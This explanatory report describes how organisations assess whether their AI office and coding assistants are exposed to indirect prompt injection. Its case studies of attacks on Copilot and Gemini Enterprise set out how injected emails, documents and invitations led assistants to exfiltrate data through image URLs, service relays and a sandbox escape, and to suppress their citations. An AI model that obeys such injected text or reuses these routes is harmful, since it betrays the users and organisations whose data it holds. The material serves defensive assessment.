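# How organisations assess whether their AI coding and office assistants are exposed to injected content

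## What injected content is and what an assessment has to find out

Injected content is text that an outsider places in something an AI assistant reads, worded so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant. The text can be in an email, a support ticket, a shared document, a web page or a file in a code repository. Each of these is a source, a place from which text reaches the assistant.

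Injected content matters to organisations because many of the assistants they now use are agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send messages, edit files or run commands as well as answer questions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps state over many turns and carries out multi-step plans. Coding agents work this way on developers' laptops, and office assistants do so in mailboxes and document stores. Whether a stranger could steer them depends on what they read and what they are allowed to do, which differ from one organisation to the next.

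### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a likely next one. The software around the model assembles that sequence. It starts with system instructions from the vendor or the developer, which describe the assistant's purpose and tools, and then adds the user's request. If the request requires outside material, the software fetches and appends it. When the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. By the end of a long task, most of the sequence may be text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

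Chat models use role tags to mark where the system's, the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end, and many applications put delimiters and a warning around fetched text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates all of these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation based on models' internal states. In its experiments, researchers wrapped identical text in different role tags and used the results to train probes, small classifiers that infer from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a passage. Across four model architectures and three ways of tagging, the style of a passage determined its assigned role, and the tags did not provide a reliable boundary.

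Language models don't enforce a difference between instructions and data, so prompt injection can't be prevented in the same way as SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Databases treat commands and data differently, and developers can enforce that difference with parameterised queries, which stop any input from running as a command. Security staff tend to treat the two problems as alike, a comparison that *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls dangerous. David C instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them, and doubts that the problem will ever be completely fixed.

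Vendors can lower the odds that injected text works, for instance by training models to rank instructions above data or by screening incoming text with a classifier. But models do not respond identically every time, as Willison (2025) stresses in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, so a text that failed once may work on the next attempt.

### From an inbound email to an unwanted action

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises unread mail, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. A harmless variant of this example is enough to show the path injected content can take.

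A stranger writes to a company's sales address with a question about opening hours. Further down, the message asks any assistant that processes it to send a short thank-you note to a second address. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant for a summary of unread mail. The assistant fetches the mail through a connector (a link that gives it access to another system, often using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP), and the stranger's message is added to the model's input after the system instructions and the employee's request. The input now contains requests for both a summary and a note, and nothing in it reliably marks the request for the note as coming from a stranger. If the model's output includes a call to the sending tool, the mail system accepts it because the assistant works under the employee's account. The employee then gets a good summary, but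 the assistant has also sent a thank-you note to someone the employee has never heard of.

Every component worked normally. The message had no malicious attachment, the login was valid, and the sending tool sent the mail. If the tool had sent the contents of the inbox instead of the thank-you note, this would have been the attack that Meta's guide describes. Sending mail is a consequential action here, meaning something the assistant can do that would harm the organisation if an outsider chose it. An assessment looks for exposure paths, each of which consists of a source that outsiders can write to, an assistant that reads it, and a consequential action that the assistant can take.

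### How the indirect attack got its name

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. According to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), this was the only kind anyone considered when the term appeared in 2022. The paper introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through content that an application retrieves. It argued that once an application retrieves text for a model, processing untrusted text becomes comparable to running untrusted code. It demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built for the study. These demonstrations were qualitative and showed that the attacks were possible, but gave no success rates, and the products have changed since.

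The paper's list of delivery routes is less dated. An assistant may retrieve injected content from a web page or a code package, or an attacker may send it, as with email. An employee can also introduce it by copying text from a website and pasting it into the assistant. A person looking at the same material may not see the injected text, because it is in an image or invisible on the page.

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains that many developers now take it to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its vendor forbids. Developers who confuse the two conclude that the problem would embarrass the vendor and is not theirs to solve. Assessors need the distinction to identify who could attack the assistant. Direct injection requires access to the assistant, while indirect injection requires only the ability to write somewhere the assistant reads.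 If the assistant reads a sales mailbox, anyone with an email account can attempt an indirect injection.

### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

Most discussion of which assistants are in danger relies on two rules of thumb. The older is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The third condition is easy to overlook. Any web request is enough to meet it, including one that loads an image, and so is a link for the user to click. A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone may file, and it could create pull requests that exposed the private data. Willison groups this case with other reports from the same few weeks, including those on GitLab's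 Duo chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the case known as EchoLeak).

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete files or change a configuration on an attacker's instructions. Greshake and colleagues had already listed fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated summaries and loss of service alongside information theft. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, links prompt injection to six of the ten risk categories in its list for agentic applications, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

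Meta built its Rule of Two partly on the trifecta and widened it. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs";
- B: it can have "access to sensitive systems or private data";
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires at least supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule leaves three designs for Email-Bot. The bot can read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), run in a test environment without real data (A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). Meta's example of a coding agent combines B and C. It works on production systems with little human involvement, and a filter on authorship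 keeps untrusted material out of its input.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without touching any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter, for instance in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it makes the rule depend on what an organisation counts as sensitive. An organisation that does not count its ticket queue or public website will conclude that its agent meets the rule, even though the agent could still damage them.

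A system that reads untrusted text (A) and holds personal data (B) can cause harm even if it cannot send or alter anything (C). David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides text in the CV to get approved for an interview. The harm in this case is the score itself. Meta sets aside misinformation in an agent's answer as a "lower consequence" outcome, but a recruiter might disagree with that ranking.

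Meta's rule applies to each session separately, so it can miss attacks that persist in an assistant's long-term memory. Chu describes a retrieved document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, and that later session may appear to satisfy the rule. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule seems most useful for quickly sorting a long list of assistants, so that those with all three properties get the closest examination.

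### What vulnerability management already does

Most organisations have a routine for finding and removing weaknesses in their software, called vulnerability management. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) describe the steps in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST. An organisation keeps an inventory of its software, down to the version of each package and library, and follows feeds that announce new flaws, most of them identified by a public CVE number. When a flaw matches something in the inventory, staff assess the risk and decide whether to accept it, reduce it (typically with a patch), transfer part of it to an insurer or service provider, or remove the software. Then they prepare the fix, install it, verify that it took effect and keep checking that it stays in place. Deadlines depend on the assessed risk. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the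 US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme for cloud security, lists the criteria as public exposure, known exploitation, automatability and technical impact. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have three days to fix flaws with the worst combination of these.

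The cycle begins when somebody finds a flaw in a particular product. The thank-you note didn't need such a flaw, and every program involved could have been the latest version. The end of the cycle doesn't fit injected content either. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, only a patch, update or upgrade removes a vulnerability completely without loss of function, and nobody has one for a model that cannot separate instructions from data.

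### Three questions and the evidence for each

An assessment therefore has to start with the organisation's own setup. It has to establish which sources outsiders can write to, what the assistant can do after reading them, and what happens when someone tries to inject content.

An organisation can identify the sources with an inventory that lists, for every assistant, where text comes from and who can write there. The software inventory from a vulnerability-management programme is of limited help, because it records which mail program runs on which machine, not who wrote the messages in the mailbox. Much of the text that looks internal also comes from outsiders. A shared drive, for example, holds applicants' CVs and suppliers' invoices, and customers may have written every ticket in the queue. The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues describe make a fair checklist for the inventory,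 including the awkward case of employees pasting text into the assistant.

A configuration audit establishes what the assistant can do. The auditor checks which connectors are on, whose account the assistant acts under, which actions need a person's approval and which outbound channels are open. Permissions should be assessed together because, as Chu observes, agents can cause harm by combining authorised actions that are each harmless alone. David C's blunt measure of the worst case is the most harm an attacker could do if given the same tools directly. His post also relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a message from an unknown correspondent should not be able to send mail from an employee's account, since few companies would let the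 correspondent do so.

Only a test shows what an assistant does when someone tries to inject instructions. Testers put a planted test file, a document containing a harmless injected instruction, where the assistant will read it, and watch whether the assistant carries the instruction out. They could use the thank-you note, with the tester's own address as the destination. Because the same file can fail once and succeed later, testers repeat the attempt and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant followed the instruction. An organisation that cannot run its own tests can use published tests of the same product, though these will have used somebody else's configuration. A local test also catches problems that an audit of settings misses, such as an approval prompt that is in the policy but never appears on the screen.

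These kinds of evidence do not carry equal weight. If a complete inventory shows no source that outsiders can write to, there is no exposure path and nothing to test. The same holds if the audit finds no consequential action, provided it counted the assistant's answers, such as the CV scores, as something that can do harm. If the assistant follows a planted instruction even once during testing, the path is open. A test in which it ignored every planted file is much weaker evidence that the path is closed, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways and the testers tried only some of them.

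## Microsoft 365 Copilot: assessing a hosted assistant from outside

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files, meetings and chats. It runs on Microsoft's servers, so a customer assessing whether an outsider could steer it can see the settings and the answers, but very little of how it produces those answers. Much of the public knowledge about that process comes from security researchers who inferred it from outside and published three sets of findings under the names EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak.

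### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Security, an AI security company, reported the EchoLeak vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Ravia (2025) gives Aim Security's account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. It began with a text-only email to an employee, which could come from any address. Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in their academic case study, *EchoLeak*, that the employer's ordinary spam and malware filters would deliver such an email because it had no harmful attachment.

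The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Before the model answers, Copilot's software searches the material the employee can open, including the mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams chats, and adds the best matches to the model's input. Many such systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email about one subject would therefore be retrieved for few questions. Aim's email was long and touched on many everyday office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

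The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but somebody did have to use Copilot. In Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject in the email, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The retrieval stage did not separate an outsider's email from the company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral class this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the access it needs. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider causes the model to draw on data the outsider has no right to see.

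Microsoft had a classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection, that should have stopped the email before it reached the model. The classifier missed the email because the instructions read as though they were meant for the employee. Ravia partly blames a shortage of real injected content for training such classifiers. Such instructions are also hard to detect because office email is full of requests for one person to compile something for another.

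The model followed the instructions and placed the most sensitive item it could find inside a web address in its answer. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the item in the server's log as soon as any computer requests the address. Copilot was supposed to remove external links from its answers, but its filter recognised only some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the language used to format those answers.

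Unlike a link, an image doesn't require a click, because the browser loads it automatically. Microsoft had also prepared for this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The policy blocked the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content for link previews and would request any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the data went out with the request. The researchers had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker.

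Source citation was the last control to fail. Copilot normally shows which emails and files it used, but the injected text included an instruction to leave this email out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken image or link.

Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in April 2025 and completed the fix on its servers in May. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said that customers did not have to do anything and that it was adding further "defense-in-depth measures". It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia reports that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack, so an assessor could not have judged a company's exposure by reviewing its configuration.

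### SearchLeak and the question inside a link

In June 2026, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, published SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could steal data including login codes, email messages and meeting details (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag it (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). The link contained a request for Copilot's enterprise search. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched for whatever the attacker had named, as if the employee had typed the request.

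SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises how two further controls then failed. Copilot displays its answer while the model is still producing it, so the browser could briefly act on an image in the answer before the software that removes unsafe content had processed it. The content security policy should then have stopped the image from loading, but the image's address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which was on the approved list. Bing then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers too.

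In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as the employee's own question rather than as content injected into a source, which makes the case closer to direct prompt injection carried out through somebody else's account. An inventory that lists only mailboxes, drives and web pages would miss it, so the inventory also needs to include any link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in.

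### ReLeak and its three exits

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research team moved with it. On 3 December 2026 the team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more chains in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). Each of them starts as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee never has to open and that Copilot reads in the course of a normal request. Microsoft's XPIA protections again failed to stop it. Infosecurity Magazine describes three ways in which the data could then leave:

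- **An image fetched through Bing.** Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its answer, and Bing requested that address from the attacker's server. Microsoft repaired this on 15 November.
- **Links in generated documents.** Copilot created a file containing an address with the data in it, and a Microsoft background service that processes files requested the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft repaired it on 11 November.
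- **The code sandbox.** Copilot can run Python code in an environment that is meant to have no network access. The researchers found a way around the restriction, and the code sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft repaired this on 17 September.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* names Teams as the service that fetched the image, while Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. Any one of the three exit routes was enough to get data out. An attacker could have combined them in case one failed, although Cato did not demonstrate all three running together.

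Employees would find it hardest to notice data leaving through the generated documents, because the background service could send it after the chat had ended. Punto Informatico reports that Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. A customer who copied that line into an audit would have wrongly recorded that data could not leave that way. The security company Rubrik had found another escape from the sandbox that year, called ChatMate, which Microsoft repaired in April according to a Japanese-language report on HeadTopics (2026).

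Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The sandbox repair therefore took four to seven weeks, and the other two repairs took about 12 to 16. Throughout, customers were exposed to flaws they did not know about and could not have patched.

Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Microsoft can search the records of its own services and Cato cannot. Not much can be inferred from customers' silence either, because an attack that leaves no citation and sends its data through Microsoft's servers gives victims little to report. At the time of publication, Microsoft's public account of ReLeak gave full details of the sandbox flaw only.

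### How Cato used AI agents to find the flaws

Cato found ReLeak through what it calls agentic red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. AI agents wrote malicious prompts and tested them on Copilot, while Cato's researchers studied how an email could get Copilot to retrieve confidential information and send it out.

Copilot suits this kind of search because success is easy to recognise. An attempt has worked if a request containing the test data reaches the researchers' own server. Partial progress is also visible, such as when Copilot retrieves the data but fails to send it. An agent can use these results to revise the email and try again, without a person reading every answer. Wording affected the outcome, according to passages TechRadar quotes from Cato's report. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked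 like a routine business requirement, and from then on it "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions".

For comparison, Aim's researchers told Fortune that they had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot for EchoLeak. Agents have not been shown to replace that work. Their clearest contribution was trying many prompts. Getting out through Bing or the sandbox also depends on knowing how Microsoft's services behave, and it is unclear how much of this the agents discovered by themselves.

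How much trust a classifier deserves depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a classifier and a model together stop 99 out of 100 injected emails, and each attempt is independent of the others. A person who tries five versions has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success, while an agent that tries 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and the real ones can't be calculated from Infosecurity Magazine's report because it doesn't say how many of Cato's attempts failed. A hosted assistant makes such a search easier in one respect, because an attacker can take out a subscription, test emails on that account until one works, and then send only that email to the target.

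### Closed exits and an open entry

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" between EchoLeak and ReLeak. One way to read the history is that Microsoft kept blocking the routes by which data could leave Copilot but did not stop injected content from getting in. Cato sells AI security products and so has an interest in its conclusion, which is worth checking against the cases.

EchoLeak and ReLeak, about a year and a half apart, both support this. In each, an email from a stranger entered Copilot's input, and business-like wording got the email past Microsoft's protections. SearchLeak is not evidence either way, because its text came in through a link.

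The best evidence comes from a different flaw, in Copilot for Word. Håkon Måløy reported it to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it in July (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents*, 2026). Hidden text in one document caused Copilot to halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting and to copy the hidden text into that report. When Copilot later used the report as a source for another draft, the same thing happened, although the original document was no longer there.

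Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and tried two fixes. It first blocked the wording Måløy had used, then moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy says the full chain worked again the next day, with modified instructions and on an even newer model, and that the attack could still be reproduced when he published. This is one researcher's account of his own finding, but it is unusually direct evidence about whether the model follows injected text, because both fixes targeted that behaviour and neither stopped it for long.

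The entry was still open, but it had become narrower. By 2026 Copilot refused injected instructions that were too direct, and Cato needed a systematic search to find a wording that worked. Reddy and Gujral also mention that Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from incoming external content, and reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

The other half of the reading gives Microsoft too much credit. The repairs closed particular routes, but data could still get out by the same type of route. EchoLeak sent data out through a Teams service that would fetch any address, SearchLeak did the same through Bing, and within weeks of SearchLeak's publication Cato reported another route through Bing. A content security policy restricts only the browser, so it has no effect on what an approved Microsoft server requests afterwards, and in the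 case of generated documents the browser was not involved at all.

Microsoft describes a layered defence in which classifiers help block high-risk prompts, Defender for Office 365 inspects inbound email, and other safeguards act on retrieved content while Copilot is running. There is a good argument for this approach, because a supplier that waited for a perfect entry control would never ship an assistant or would ship one without protection. With several layers, an attacker has to get past all of them. The researchers who found EchoLeak had to discard or rework one route after another because a filter removed plain links, the browser blocked the image, and SharePoint required the employee's consent. Controls on outgoing data are also ordinary software, so engineers can test and correct them in ways that aren't possible with a model's reading of an email. If the model follows an injected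 instruction but cannot send anything out, the problem is much smaller than a theft.

How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail independently. If four controls each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. An attacker who can work on the controls one at a time has a better chance than that. Aim found separate bypasses for the classifier, the link filter and the content security policy, then combined them. Microsoft says its classifiers may not be available in every Copilot scenario, so some paths may have fewer layers than others.

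Controls on outbound traffic would not have helped in Måløy's case, because the halved figures never left the company. Layered defence seems to have made data theft through Copilot difficult enough that skilled teams have to chain several flaws together. It has done less to keep Copilot's writing accurate after it reads a stranger's text. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and the later findings give little reason to think that the pattern has ended.

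### What a customer can check

A company that uses Copilot can establish what an attacker would gain if Copilot obeyed injected instructions. The auditor should first list what Copilot is allowed to retrieve. For most employees this includes a mailbox, so outsiders can put content into at least one source by sending an email. If the company's version offers a way to keep external mail out of Copilot's input, the auditor should record whether it is on. Excluding that mail makes Copilot less useful to employees who deal with customers all day.

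Copilot can read files beyond those an employee selects for a task. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and also picked up the malicious market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. Microsoft says Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings. An auditor can check how this works in a particular organisation by giving Copilot a few typical drafting tasks and noting which items it selected and who could have written them.

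Copilot can open whatever the employee using it can open, and eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that a successful attack could expose all of it. Employees often have more access than the company intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* lists the usual causes as outdated sharing settings, public links and groups with too many rights. Auditors should begin with the accounts that have the widest access, because an attacker can choose whom to email. Tightening permissions limits what an injected instruction can reach, but it does not make Copilot any less likely to follow one.

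Sensitivity labels mark a document or email as confidential so that policies can restrict its use. They need testing as well as a check of the settings. Microsoft has acknowledged a flaw that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies that should have prevented it. Microsoft says it has fixed the flaw. A tester can label a harmless email as confidential, place copies in several folders, and ask Copilot for a summary from an ordinary employee's account. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after major updates.

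If Copilot can search the web, it reads pages that outsiders can write to, and its search terms leave the company. The auditor should find out who has web access and whether their work requires it. Turning it off is sensible for people who handle confidential material, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the instructions arrived by email and the data began to leave when the browser loaded an image.

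Audit logs are useful only if they record what Copilot read. In EchoLeak, the injected text suppressed the citation, so an investigator could not have found the email from the answer alone. A tester can ask a question that draws on a known external message and check whether the log names that message, even when the answer doesn't. In cases like Måløy's, where Copilot has already copied the injected text into an internal report, the next session's log will point to a colleague's file instead of the original source, and somebody has to trace that file back to its sources.

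Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, argues in People Matters that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is "Whac-a-Mole". He recommends that companies focus on detecting misuse and reacting fast. He is probably right that permissions will never be perfect. But data can leave within moments of an answer, and a later alert can only help limit the damage, so monitoring does not reduce the need to work on permissions.

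### What only Microsoft can check

Customers cannot inspect the classifier and model that determine whether Copilot follows instructions in a particular email. Microsoft can measure how much injected content the classifier misses and knows which Copilot features use it. A customer can plant test files containing instructions and observe the outcome. If Copilot does not follow the instructions in a file, the customer will not usually know whether the classifier removed them, the model disregarded them or the search never retrieved the file.

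Customers can see only part of how Copilot renders its answers. The browser receives the content security policy, so a technically skilled customer can read the list of approved sites, as Aim's researchers did. The list does not show which of those sites will fetch another address on request. Aim had to examine the services one by one to find out, whereas Microsoft has the source code. Microsoft's engineers can also look directly for timing faults like SearchLeak's, which let the browser act on an image before the clean-up had finished. Outsiders can find such a fault only by chance or by triggering it.

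The background services and the sandbox are harder for the customer to assess. When a Microsoft server opens a link in a saved document, the request does not cross the customer's network, so the customer's firewall cannot block or record it. For the sandbox, the customer had to rely on a sentence in the documentation, which Cato proved wrong.

Customers can ask Microsoft which Copilot features run without the injection classifier, which Microsoft services will request a web address that Copilot has written, and whether, after repairing a flaw, Microsoft searched its records for earlier use of it. They can also ask about the repairs themselves, which Microsoft installs on its own servers. This protects all customers without requiring them to patch anything, but it leaves them with no version number to compare or update to verify. Unless somebody repeats the attack, they have to take Microsoft's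 word that a flaw is gone.

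## Gemini Enterprise: listing every source an assistant reads

Gemini Enterprise is Google's office assistant for companies. It answers employees' questions from the company's mail, calendars and documents, and from other vendors' systems if an administrator connects them. In December 2025 Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack that could steal data through Gemini Enterprise much as EchoLeak could through Copilot. An outsider could plant the attack text in several places, none of which would appear on a list of the company's AI products.

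### How outside text reached Gemini Enterprise

An attacker could email an employee, invite them to a calendar event or share a Google Doc with them, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The employee did not have to open any of these. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives an example from Noma in which the attacker shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks Gemini Enterprise for the company's budgets, the assistant retrieves the document and follows its instructions, which might be to collect every file containing the word "confidential" or "salary". The stolen data is sent out in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate.

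Administrators choose in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, and it then has standing access to them for every employee's questions, as Noma explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An administrator's single decision to connect Google Drive therefore covered every document that outsiders later shared with employees. Google Cloud's *Connect to Google Drive*, written when the product was called Agentspace, explains that the assistant searches Drive directly and keeps no copy of the files in its own index. A shared document therefore probably didn't have to enter a search index first, and it could have turned up in a search the same day.

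Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 (May, according to SecurityWeek) and worked with Google on a fix until November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search (its platform for building search applications) work with the systems that index and retrieve content. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows as Gemini Enterprise.

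It is hard to tell from outside how much this fixed. Noma wrote in its own post that the fix dealt with the core issue, the model's confusion of content with instructions. But Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and that Noma did not know whether Google now cleans the content, parses it differently or retrieves it another way. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the general problem is not something "you “solve” and move on" from. Customers should assume that emails, invitations and shared documents still reach the model.

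### One product, many sources

Google Cloud's *Connect a third-party data source* lists 18 generally available connectors for Gemini Enterprise and another 79 in public preview. They include connectors for customer-service systems such as Zendesk, the sales database HubSpot, the code host GitHub and the survey tool SurveyMonkey. There is also one for custom MCP servers, which lets a company attach systems that are not on Google's list. Two companies with the same licence may therefore have very different exposure, but a list of AI products would show the same single entry for both.

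A connector can also cover several sources. Gemini Enterprise creates a separate data store for each type of content, so it splits Jira Cloud, a system for tracking tasks and requests, into issues, attachments, comments and worklogs. If a company uses Jira as a help desk, customers may be able to file issues and add comments, while only employees can log their hours. An inventory with a single line for Jira would not show that difference.

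Assistants from other vendors may read the same sources. Lovable's *Gemini Enterprise* describes a connector for Lovable, a tool that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. The connector lets those apps search a company's Gemini Enterprise data. Each connection uses one Google account, shared by all the projects linked to it, so an app's users get answers based on whatever that account can open, which may be more than they could open themselves. The connector can't trigger Gemini Enterprise's own actions, such as sending an email, but the app may have other ways to send data out.

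### The fields of the inventory

The inventory is easiest to keep as a table with one row per source. The right-hand column below shows an invented entry for a folder that a company shares with its suppliers.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The smallest store whose content all comes from the same group of writers | "Supplier documents" folder in Google Drive |
| Owner | A person with the authority to restrict or close it | Head of purchasing |
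| Who can write to it | Everyone whose text can end up there, and how it gets there | Purchasing staff; 40 suppliers with edit rights; anyone whose attachment an employee saves there |
| How text reaches the assistant | Live search, indexed copy, upload or paste, with any filters | Live search, no folder filter |
| Formats that can hide text | File types, and the parts of them that people rarely see | Spreadsheets with hidden sheets, documents with comments, PDFs |
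| Which assistants read it | Every assistant, app and agent, and the account it uses | Gemini Enterprise, under each employee's account; one app built by the purchasing team |
| Consequential actions in the same session | Everything the assistant can do after reading it | Send email, create calendar events, share files |

**Who can write to it** is the field people most often get wrong, because they fill it in from the permission settings. Those settings list the accounts with edit rights, but not the people who can email an address or fill in a web form.

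Calendars are easy to overlook for the same reason. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers at Miggo Security put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the employee asked Gemini about their schedule, it wrote a summary of their private meetings on a particular day into a new calendar event and gave the employee a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw. In an inventory, the calendar belongs in two fields, as a source that outsiders can write to by invitation and as an outbound channel.

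A file's owner may not have written it. Google Cloud's current guide to connecting Drive, *Set up a Google Drive data store*, tells administrators to make documents accessible by keeping them in a shared drive the company owns or by making somebody in the company their owner. Documents owned by outsiders may therefore no longer appear in searches, which a tester can check by sharing a harmless one from a private account. Even if they don't appear, an employee who copies a supplier's document into a company folder becomes the owner of a file that contains the supplier's text.

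Whether an assistant searches a source live or reads an indexed copy matters most when somebody has to remove a malicious file. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, compares the two methods. Live search reads the source's current contents, so deleting the file removes it from later results. An indexed copy is only as current as the last synchronisation, so the assistant may keep retrieving a file after its owner has deleted it.

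This field should also list any filters. Administrators can limit the Drive connector to particular folders and shared drives, or exclude some. A company that allowed only folders closed to outsiders would block the shared-document route in GeminiJack, but attackers could still use mail and invitations.

**Formats that can hide text** may contain words that software extracts but a person would not normally see, such as speaker notes in presentations, hidden rows in spreadsheets, tracked changes, image descriptions and document properties. Emails often contain a formatted version and a plain-text version of the same message, and the two can differ. An auditor can compare the text that the assistant's software extracts from a few typical files with what appears on the screen. Hidden text makes an attack harder for employees to notice, but visible injected content can also work, so a source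 that holds only plain text still belongs in the inventory.

**Consequential actions** change as vendors add features. Google Cloud gives a launch date for each action. The GitHub connector has been able to push files and merge code changes since March 2026, and to start automated workflows since July. The Asana connector can create tasks without showing a preview or asking for confirmation. Administrators choose which actions to enable, so the inventory should record the enabled actions, and somebody should recheck it whenever Google Cloud adds more.

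Permissions are worth comparing with the enabled actions. Google Cloud says the Drive connector's permissions cover copying, sharing, deleting and updating files. If the assistant can share a file with an outside address, data can leave the company even with email switched off.

The source and the action can belong to different connectors. Text in a Zendesk ticket could lead the assistant to send an email through Outlook if both connectors are available in the session. Some outbound channels don't belong to any connector. GeminiJack sent data out through an image in an answer, which no list of connector actions would include, so this field should also cover anything the chat window loads by itself. Coding agents need the same fields but also read other sources, such as instruction files in a repository.

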